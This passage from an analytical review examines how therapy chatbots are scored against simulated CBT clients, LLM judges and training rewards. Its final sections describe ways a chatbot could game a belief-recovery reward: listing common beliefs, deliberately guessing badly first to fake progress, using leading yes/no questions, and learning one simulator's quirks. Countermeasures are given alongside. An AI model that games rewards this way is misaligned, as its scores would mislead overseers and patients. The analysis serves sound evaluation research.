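Scores like these can improve no matter which belief the chatbot works on. In *Steering the Compass*, GPT-4o played 20 clients based on PATIENT-Ψ diagrams. Clients' positive feelings rose from 2.04 to 2.97 with GPT-4o as counsellor and to 3.10 with a much smaller model trained to follow CBT strategies. Their negative feelings fell from 3.49 to 2.10 and 1.97, respectively. The counsellors' results differed by 0.13 on each scale, while both changed the scores by about 1 point or more. Without a deliberately poor counsellor for comparison, we can't tell how much of that shared improvement any friendly conversation would have produced.

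In CCD-CBT, with the same therapist model, positive feelings rose by 5.98 points for clients with a positive attitude but by only 2.56 for clients with a negative one. The baseline is also questionable, because the judge inferred the client's feelings before the session from the diagram alone, and afterwards from the diagram and the conversation. The diagram lists little except troubles, so a client who merely answers questions with some interest may seem to have improved. Liu and colleagues could check for this by having the judge score a conversation unrelated to the client's troubles, such as one about the weather.

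Belief ratings would have a similar problem because simulated clients change their beliefs so easily. Sabour and colleagues write that such clients accept new interpretations without resistance and resolve core issues in one session, which inflates the scores of the chatbots they talk to. Counsellors and students who practised with the simulated patients in *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) wanted them to show more resistance and ambivalence.

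To measure how much of the change is specific to the right belief, an evaluator could run two copies of the same session. In an invented example, the man rates "I am out of control" at 90 beforehand. In one copy the chatbot works on control, and the rating falls to 40. In the other it argues just as warmly and confidently that he isn't a failure, and his rating for "I am out of control" falls to 50. Then

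specific change = drop when the chatbot works on the belief − drop when it works on another belief = 50 − 40 = 10.

Four fifths of the improvement in the first session also happened when the chatbot worked on a belief the man doesn't hold. Without that comparison, the first session would suggest a very successful treatment.

The contrasting therapist has to be confident and pleasant but wrong about the client. *PatientHub* (2026), a framework for running different patient simulators under the same conditions, includes a "bad" therapist who is dismissive and lacks empathy. This can test whether a client reacts to rudeness, but a client could resist a rude therapist and still agree with everything a polite one said. CARS clients have the same limitation, because their resistance depends on their beliefs about counselling.

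Some spillover between beliefs is realistic. If the man learns that a late start doesn't ruin the day, he may also feel a little less out of control. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) runs simulated clients from a network of thoughts, emotions and behaviours, with arrows showing how one affects another. Before each reply, the client model records which psychological state is active. An author could use such a network to specify which beliefs should weaken together, and an evaluator could check whether a belief was active when the chatbot challenged it. Li and colleagues tested how varied and realistic the clients were, but a network like theirs would also suit tests of belief change.

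The closest existing design may be PUPPET, a simulator by Xu and colleagues that *PsyInterviewee* describes. Its expert-written rules determine how each kind of intervention changes the patient's mental state. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* points out that covering a wider range of patients might require more rules.

Rules of this kind could stop the client from yielding to everyone, but they would make belief change less informative. If an author decides that "I am out of control" weakens only after a turn that tests it, a fall in the rating mostly confirms that such a turn took place, which the coder has already recorded in the targeting score. If the author leaves the client free to respond, the rating may fall even when the chatbot is confidently wrong. For now, belief ratings are more useful for finding clients who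 give in too easily than for deciding which chatbot is the better therapist.

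## Formulation scores compared with judge ratings, and their use in training

If the chatbots that recover the most beliefs also get the highest ratings for therapy skill, an LLM judge could produce the same ranking from the transcripts without an answer key. Kim and colleagues tested whether the two measures agree by rating MindVoyager's sessions on the CTRS and comparing the ratings with the exposure rate and the similarity score.

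### Six models, three scores

The ratings cover six CTRS items, three for general counselling skill and three for CBT. They appear to be percentages of the maximum.

| Therapist model | Normal clients: exposure | Similarity | CTRS | Hard clients: exposure | CTRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 93.88 | 21.91 | 94.02 | 93.88 | 95.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.53 | 15.46 | 89.00 | 57.14 | 86.62 |
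| Camel | 72.45 | 18.75 | 83.82 | 55.10 | 83.05 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.98 | 18.37 | 83.62 | 97.96 | 81.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.45 | 19.00 | 83.61 | 61.22 | 82.60 |
| GPT-4o | 53.06 | 20.00 | 81.27 | 44.90 | 78.80 |

For normal clients, CTRS ratings have a correlation of 0.55 with exposure and 0.20 with similarity. Kim and colleagues describe the measures as slightly correlated but not directly related, and conclude that existing ratings are not enough to evaluate exploration.

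Six models are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.55 runs from about −0.47 to 0.94. The results can also change greatly when one model is removed. Without Claude-3.5-Haiku, the correlation with exposure falls to 0.32, and the correlation with similarity goes from 0.20 to −0.99.

The similarity score also doesn't separate the six models on normal clients. Its standard deviation across them is 2.1 percentage points, and samples of this size would produce a spread of about 2.2 points by chance even if all six were equally good. The score's correlation with any other measure is therefore not very informative.

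The published similarity scores correlate with CTRS at 0.54 for hard clients and −0.03 for easy ones. The denominators suggest that the easy and hard similarity columns were swapped in publication. If so, the correlations are −0.16 for hard clients and 0.33 for easy ones.

Even a reliably low correlation would not show that a formulation score is useful, because random numbers would also correlate poorly with CTRS. The score has to help predict something that matters, such as whether clients improve. Let F be the formulation score, R the rating and Y the client's improvement. The extra share of the variation in Y that F explains, once R is known, is

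(r(F,Y) − r(R,Y) × r(F,R))² / (1 − r(F,R)²).

Suppose the formulation score and the judge rating each correlate at 0.30 with client improvement. If they correlate with each other at 0.55, the formulation score explains 2.6% of the variation in improvement beyond what the judge rating explains. If they correlate at 0.20, it explains a further 6.0%. Kim and colleagues estimated the correlation between the two scores for simulated clients, but they had no real clients from whom to estimate how either score correlates with improvement.

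Llama-3.1-70B opened the whole diagram for 98% of hard clients but got the second-lowest CTRS rating, while Llama-3.1-8B opened it for 57% and got the second-highest. One explanation is that the larger model asked searching questions and the CTRS judge didn't give it credit for them. Another is that it had learned a style of question that GPT-4o-mini, which ran the gate, tended to reward. Clinicians could judge which explanation is right by reading both models' transcripts alongside the diagrams.

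The CTRS judge was probably lenient as well. Its prompt caps scores at 4 out of 6 if there is any deficiency, however minor. If the ratings are percentages, Claude-3.5-Haiku averaged 5.7 per item with hard clients, so at least 86% of its item scores must have been above 4. The judge apparently detected almost no deficiencies, even though this model varied its strategies less from client to client than any of the others.

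### Nineteen counsellors and clients who resist

A larger comparison by Qin and colleagues used judge ratings but no formulation score. It tested 19 counsellor models: four general-purpose language models, eleven built for counselling, and four versions of their own system, STREAMS. Each model talked to the same 30 CARS clients, who resist when a counsellor confirms their fears about counselling. Each also talked to cooperative clients modelled on PATIENT-Ψ. DeepSeek-v3.2, one of the counsellor models, also played all the clients and judged the sessions with the rating scales from *PsychEval*.

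The table shows nine of the 19. In STREAMS-RG, GPT-5.4 writes the replies and a small trained model chooses the strategy. In STREAMS-RL, a smaller model writes the replies. PsychEval rescales the CTRS, so scores can exceed 6.

| Counsellor | CTRS, resistant clients | CTRS, cooperative clients | Working alliance, resistant | Depression, resistant (lower is better) | Client turns with resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
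| GPT-5.4 | 9.33 | 8.52 | 6.91 | 3.40 | 26% |
| STREAMS-RG | 8.94 | 9.75 | 4.96 | 3.07 | 19% |
| Gemini-3.1 | 8.60 | 7.62 | 5.12 | 3.32 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 8.33 | 7.13 | 5.12 | 2.60 | 43% |
| STREAMS-RL | 7.87 | 9.28 | 5.19 | 2.48 | 23% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 7.86 | 7.44 | 4.67 | 2.57 | 52% |
| SoulChat2.0 | 5.39 | 7.06 | 3.28 | 1.86 | 23% |
| Camel | 4.70 | 6.20 | 2.42 | 2.10 | 43% |
| PsyChat | 0.98 | 1.58 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 25% |

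The general-purpose models scored highest on most of the scales. All four also got higher CTRS scores with resistant clients than with cooperative ones, by 0.42 to 1.20 points, even though resistant clients should be harder to treat. Qin and colleagues attribute this to avoidance. When the client resisted, these models used safe strategies, mainly explaining psychology and asking about the client's experience, and did not address the resistance. The conversation stayed smooth, so the judge scored it higher.

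This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. Qin and colleagues report that clients cooperated in more than 70% of turns with the general-purpose models, but they also report explicit resistance in 43% of turns with DeepSeek and 52% with MiniMax. They treat GPT-5.4's resistance rate of 26% as low and a sign of avoidance, but STREAMS-RL's 23% as moderate and a sign of real engagement. They also count asking about the client's experience as avoidance when GPT-5.4 does it and as good practice when STREAMS-RL does.

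Qin and colleagues also developed a measure of responsiveness that needs no judge. It asks how closely each counsellor reply c depends on the client's previous turn p, and gives more weight to client turns that were hard to predict:

responsiveness = Σ wₜ × pmi(pₜ; cₜ₊₁) / Σ wₜ, where wₜ = −log₂ P(pₜ).

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is high when a reply is much more likely after a particular client turn than in general. With resistant clients, GPT-5.4 scored 1.15, the highest of all 19, and STREAMS-RL scored 0.79. Qin and colleagues interpret GPT-5.4's score as skill at defusing resistance without working on it. A reader who didn't already suspect avoidance might conclude that GPT-5.4 paid close attention to what the client said.

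The study's human ratings don't settle this, because the four CBT practitioners rated only six models, none of them general-purpose. Qin and colleagues say that these ratings contradict the LLM judge's rankings, but the two agree at least on which of the six is best. The practitioners put STREAMS-RG first on all three of their scales, and it also had the highest CTRS score of the six.

The ratings also conflict with each other. GPT-5.4 has the best CTRS score of the 19 and the worst depression score, while PsyChat has the worst CTRS score and the second-best depression score. GPT-5.4 may have left its clients feeling worse, or it may have lost points for drawing them out. The judge infers depression from the transcript, so a client who talks openly about hopelessness will seem more depressed than one who says little.

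A formulation score could help here, because each client had a known diagram. Qin and colleagues' design gives 570 conversations with resistant clients, and a scorer could check in each one whether the client voiced the core belief and whether the counsellor could name it afterwards. If GPT-5.4 was avoiding the client's difficulties, it should do badly on both. With 19 models, a correlation of 0.55 between formulation scores and CTRS would have a confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.80, which is wide but excludes zero.

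### What judges get wrong and what they get right

An LLM judge can identify a client's beliefs and still misjudge how realistic the client sounds. Across their 40 conversations with PATIENT-Ψ, experts rated the client's realism at an average of 4.10 out of 5. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 rated the same conversations 3.53 and Llama 3 rated them 3.06. Both models rated the plain GPT-4 client higher on every aspect of realism, although the experts had found it less realistic. Yet GPT-4 identified the client's core beliefs about as accurately as the experts did.

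Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 learned much about CBT in training but tends to express it explicitly, as a therapist would. It may therefore rate a client as realistic when he explains his own thinking clearly. This is a reason to use LLM judges to compare a formulation with an answer key, and to be more careful about using them to rate how good a session was.

The reversal doesn't always occur. When Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two clients seemed more human, it chose MindVoyager's client over a simple prompted client in 88 of 100 comparisons. The other 12 were ties, meaning that GPT-4 changed its answer when the order of the clients was switched. All these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

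Judges also agree much more closely with people when rating therapists. In *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment in Motivational Interviewing* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini played novice, intermediate and expert therapists with 102 simulated CBT patients. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rated the sessions from 0 to 6 on each of eleven CTRS items. Its average ratings were 0.83 for novices, 2.18 for intermediates and 4.38 for experts. Sixteen people also rated ten of the CBT sessions. On a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.769 between individual raters and 0.934 between the judge and their average.

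The second figure is higher partly because the average of 16 people's ratings is steadier than one person's. When the researchers compared each person with the average of the other 15, the median agreement was 0.877, so the judge still did slightly better than a typical rater. But only three of the 16 were physicians. The other 13 came from an online recruitment site, and the stated requirement was English as a first language. The therapists were also designed to differ sharply, and people agree more easily about a very bad session and a very good one than about two competent ones.

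None of the raters had a hidden core belief to compare the session with. In the same study, the researchers added written feedback to the novice therapist's prompt and ran the sessions again. Nine of the eleven scores rose significantly, but the score for focusing on key cognitions or behaviours did not, which suggests that focusing on the right belief needs separate attention.

Ratings still cover much that a belief key leaves out. PsychEval has 18 measures, including the working alliance, empathy, symptoms, long-term strategy and ethical safety. Suppose the man who missed his alarm says that some mornings he wishes he hadn't woken up. The chatbot has to ask whether he is thinking of suicide, even if one more question on the original topic would have revealed his core belief. A chatbot that ignored the remark and went on to name the belief would get full marks if it were scored only against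 the key.

Timing is another example, because the diagram has no entry for when the man is ready to talk about rehab. He may be ready in the second session or only in the sixth, depending on how safe he feels. An experienced rater may notice that he went quiet when the chatbot raised the subject.

PsychEval's profiles for CBT clients already contain core beliefs, so an evaluator could report formulation scores alongside PsychEval's ratings. The profiles come from 369 published case reports. Its developers acknowledge that such reports underrepresent acute suicidality and highly resistant clients, so good safety ratings on these cases would not show that a chatbot is safe with people at high risk.

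### What would validate a formulation score

Expert supervisors could check a formulation score in two ways. With the client's diagram, they can judge whether the automatic score matched the right texts. They can also work from the transcript alone and judge whether they would want a therapist to use the formulation. A score could pass the first check and fail the second, because the diagram might poorly describe what the client expressed.

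A practical test would give supervisors two chatbots' formulations of the same client and ask which is better. Suppose supervisors prefer the formulation with the higher automatic score in 74% of cases, and two supervisors agree with each other in 77%. The score would then be nearly as good as a second supervisor's opinion, whereas 55% agreement would be only slightly better than chance.

A useful score should also remain stable when a different language model plays the client. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for both the client and the gate, and report no results with another client model. Qin and colleagues tested the realism of four client models, but used only DeepSeek-v3.2 as the client when comparing the 19 counsellors.

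More conversations with the same client model don't solve this. Suppose, as an invented example, that real differences between therapist models account for a variance of 60, and that a further 30 comes from some therapist models happening to get on better with a particular client model. Random variation between sessions adds 600, which averages down to 10 over 60 sessions. The share of the variance that reflects the therapist models themselves is

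60 / (60 + 30/k + 600/(60k)),

where k is the number of client models, each used for 60 sessions. With one client model the share is 60%, and even unlimited sessions would raise it only to 67%. With four client models it is 86%. An evaluator who can afford 240 sessions per therapist model should therefore divide them among four client models.

The hardest and most important requirement is that formulation scores predict results with real clients. There is no answer key for a real client's beliefs, so a researcher would have to score the chatbots on simulated clients first and then measure how real people fare with them. Comparing only a handful of chatbots would have the same problem as comparing the six models in MindVoyager, because the chatbots would also differ in warmth, reply length and much else.

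A better approach would be to build two versions of one chatbot with equal CTRS ratings but different formulation scores, then randomly assign real clients to them under clinical supervision. If clients of the higher-scoring version improved more, the formulation score would have predicted a difference that the ratings did not. The trial would need about 390 clients in each group to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% power.

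The existing studies do not go nearly this far. Qin and colleagues, for example, describe their results as evidence of how counsellors perform in simulated conversations, and explicitly not as evidence that those counsellors help real people.

### What STREAMS learns to do

A flawed test can mislead readers, and using it as a training reward also changes how the chatbot behaves. STREAMS shows how this might happen. It has two parts, which Qin and colleagues call the Thinker and the Presenter. The Thinker, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, picks one of 15 strategies, such as encouragement, confrontation or drawing out automatic thoughts. The Presenter turns that strategy into a reply.

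Both parts first learned from 2,000 conversations that GPT-5.4 had written, using about 80 examples of resistance from a CBT manual. The Thinker then practised with simulated clients and received rewards:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The client's emotion score rises | In proportion to the rise, up to +1 |
| The client's emotion score falls | In proportion to the fall, down to −1 |
| The session moves to the next stage | +0.5 |
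| The session moves to the next stage while the emotion score is above 70 | +2.5 |
| A step departs from the current stage | −0.1 |

The CARS client has its own 0-to-100 score, which reflects how engaged and positive it is in the conversation. An independent classifier checks changes in emotion to make it harder for the Thinker to earn rewards for improvements that haven't happened.

The session outline includes an optional stage for working down to the core belief, but the Thinker is rewarded for moving through the stages whether or not the belief it reaches is correct.

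Suppose the man who missed his alarm has an emotion score of 74. The chatbot asks what happens when he tries to stop himself after a slip, which upsets him and lowers his score to 66. The chatbot loses up to 1 point for the drop and earns nothing for what his answer reveals. If it then moves on to the next stage, it gets 0.5 points instead of the 2.5 it would have received for offering some encouragement and moving on without asking. It can still recover by calming him down before the next stage, because later rewards count as much as earlier ones, but it has only 35 turns.

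With resistant clients, adding rewards to training on examples raised the CTRS score from 7.37 to 7.87 and working alliance from 4.82 to 5.19. But the practitioners rated STREAMS-RL's progress after resistance at 3.51 out of 5, lower than its other scores would suggest. Qin and colleagues attribute this to rigid use of strategies.

STREAMS also had two advantages in the test. It had practised with CARS clients, and the Thinker received the client's current emotion score from the simulator at every turn. With a real client, the chatbot would have to estimate that score.

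### Paying for recovered beliefs

A reward could instead depend on whether the chatbot names the beliefs in the client's diagram. Neither TherapyGym's reward nor the STREAMS reward does this. Such a reward would encourage a chatbot to find out what troubles the client, provided that guessing doesn't earn as high a reward.

The easiest way to exploit the score is to list common beliefs. In PATIENT-Ψ-CM, a chatbot that assigned every client the nine most frequent of the 19 core beliefs would get a micro-F1 of 0.51 without asking anything. Reinforcement learning would probably find such a list, because the list works with every client, unlike a good question, which works only with some.

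One countermeasure is to train on paired clients like those proposed for testing whether a chatbot names the right belief. For each client, the reward is

1 if the chatbot names his own belief, minus 1 if it names his twin's belief.

Any fixed answer, including one that names both beliefs, then earns an average of zero across the pair.

Rewarding improvement over a guess made before the conversation would also discourage lists, but if the same chatbot makes both guesses, it can learn to guess badly at first so that the second guess looks like progress. The first guess should come from a separate copy of the model that training doesn't change.

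Leading questions are harder to prevent. Suppose the client model has the diagram in its prompt and answers honestly when the chatbot suggests a belief. The chatbot can then narrow down the list by asking, for example, whether the belief is more about coping or about other people. If the client holds only one of the 19 beliefs, five yes-or-no questions are enough to find it, since 2⁵ = 32. The chatbot would name the belief correctly without learning to explore anything.

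Some of the training clients should agree with false suggestions as readily as with true ones, so that this strategy becomes useless. Agreement from these clients doesn't show what they believe, so the chatbot has to ask open questions and listen to the answers. Other clients should correct wrong suggestions in their own words, or the chatbot may learn to ignore corrections. Any separate reward for elicitation should count only what the client said before the chatbot suggested it.

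A chatbot can also learn the habits of one simulator. If a client model nearly always says "what's the point" when the key contains "I am trapped", the chatbot would learn to infer that belief from the phrase, although many people say it for other reasons. It could also learn which wording opens the gate. Both tricks would raise its score in training but fail with a client played by another model.

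Training with several client models reduces the reward from such tricks, and testing with a client model left out of training shows how much the chatbot still relies on them. If it names the right belief for 80% of clients played by familiar models but only 50% of those played by the unfamiliar one, much of its apparent skill came from knowing the simulators. The diagrams used for testing should also be kept out of training. CARS and TherapyGym both draw on the 106 diagrams in PATIENT-Ψ-CM, so a chatbot trained in either may otherwise be tested on beliefs it was already rewarded for naming.

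Having people play the clients is a stricter check than using simulated clients, though it still doesn't test a model with real ones. Schmidgall and colleagues trained a psychiatric intake model on simulated patients, and it kept only about three fifths of its advantage when psychiatrists played the patients.
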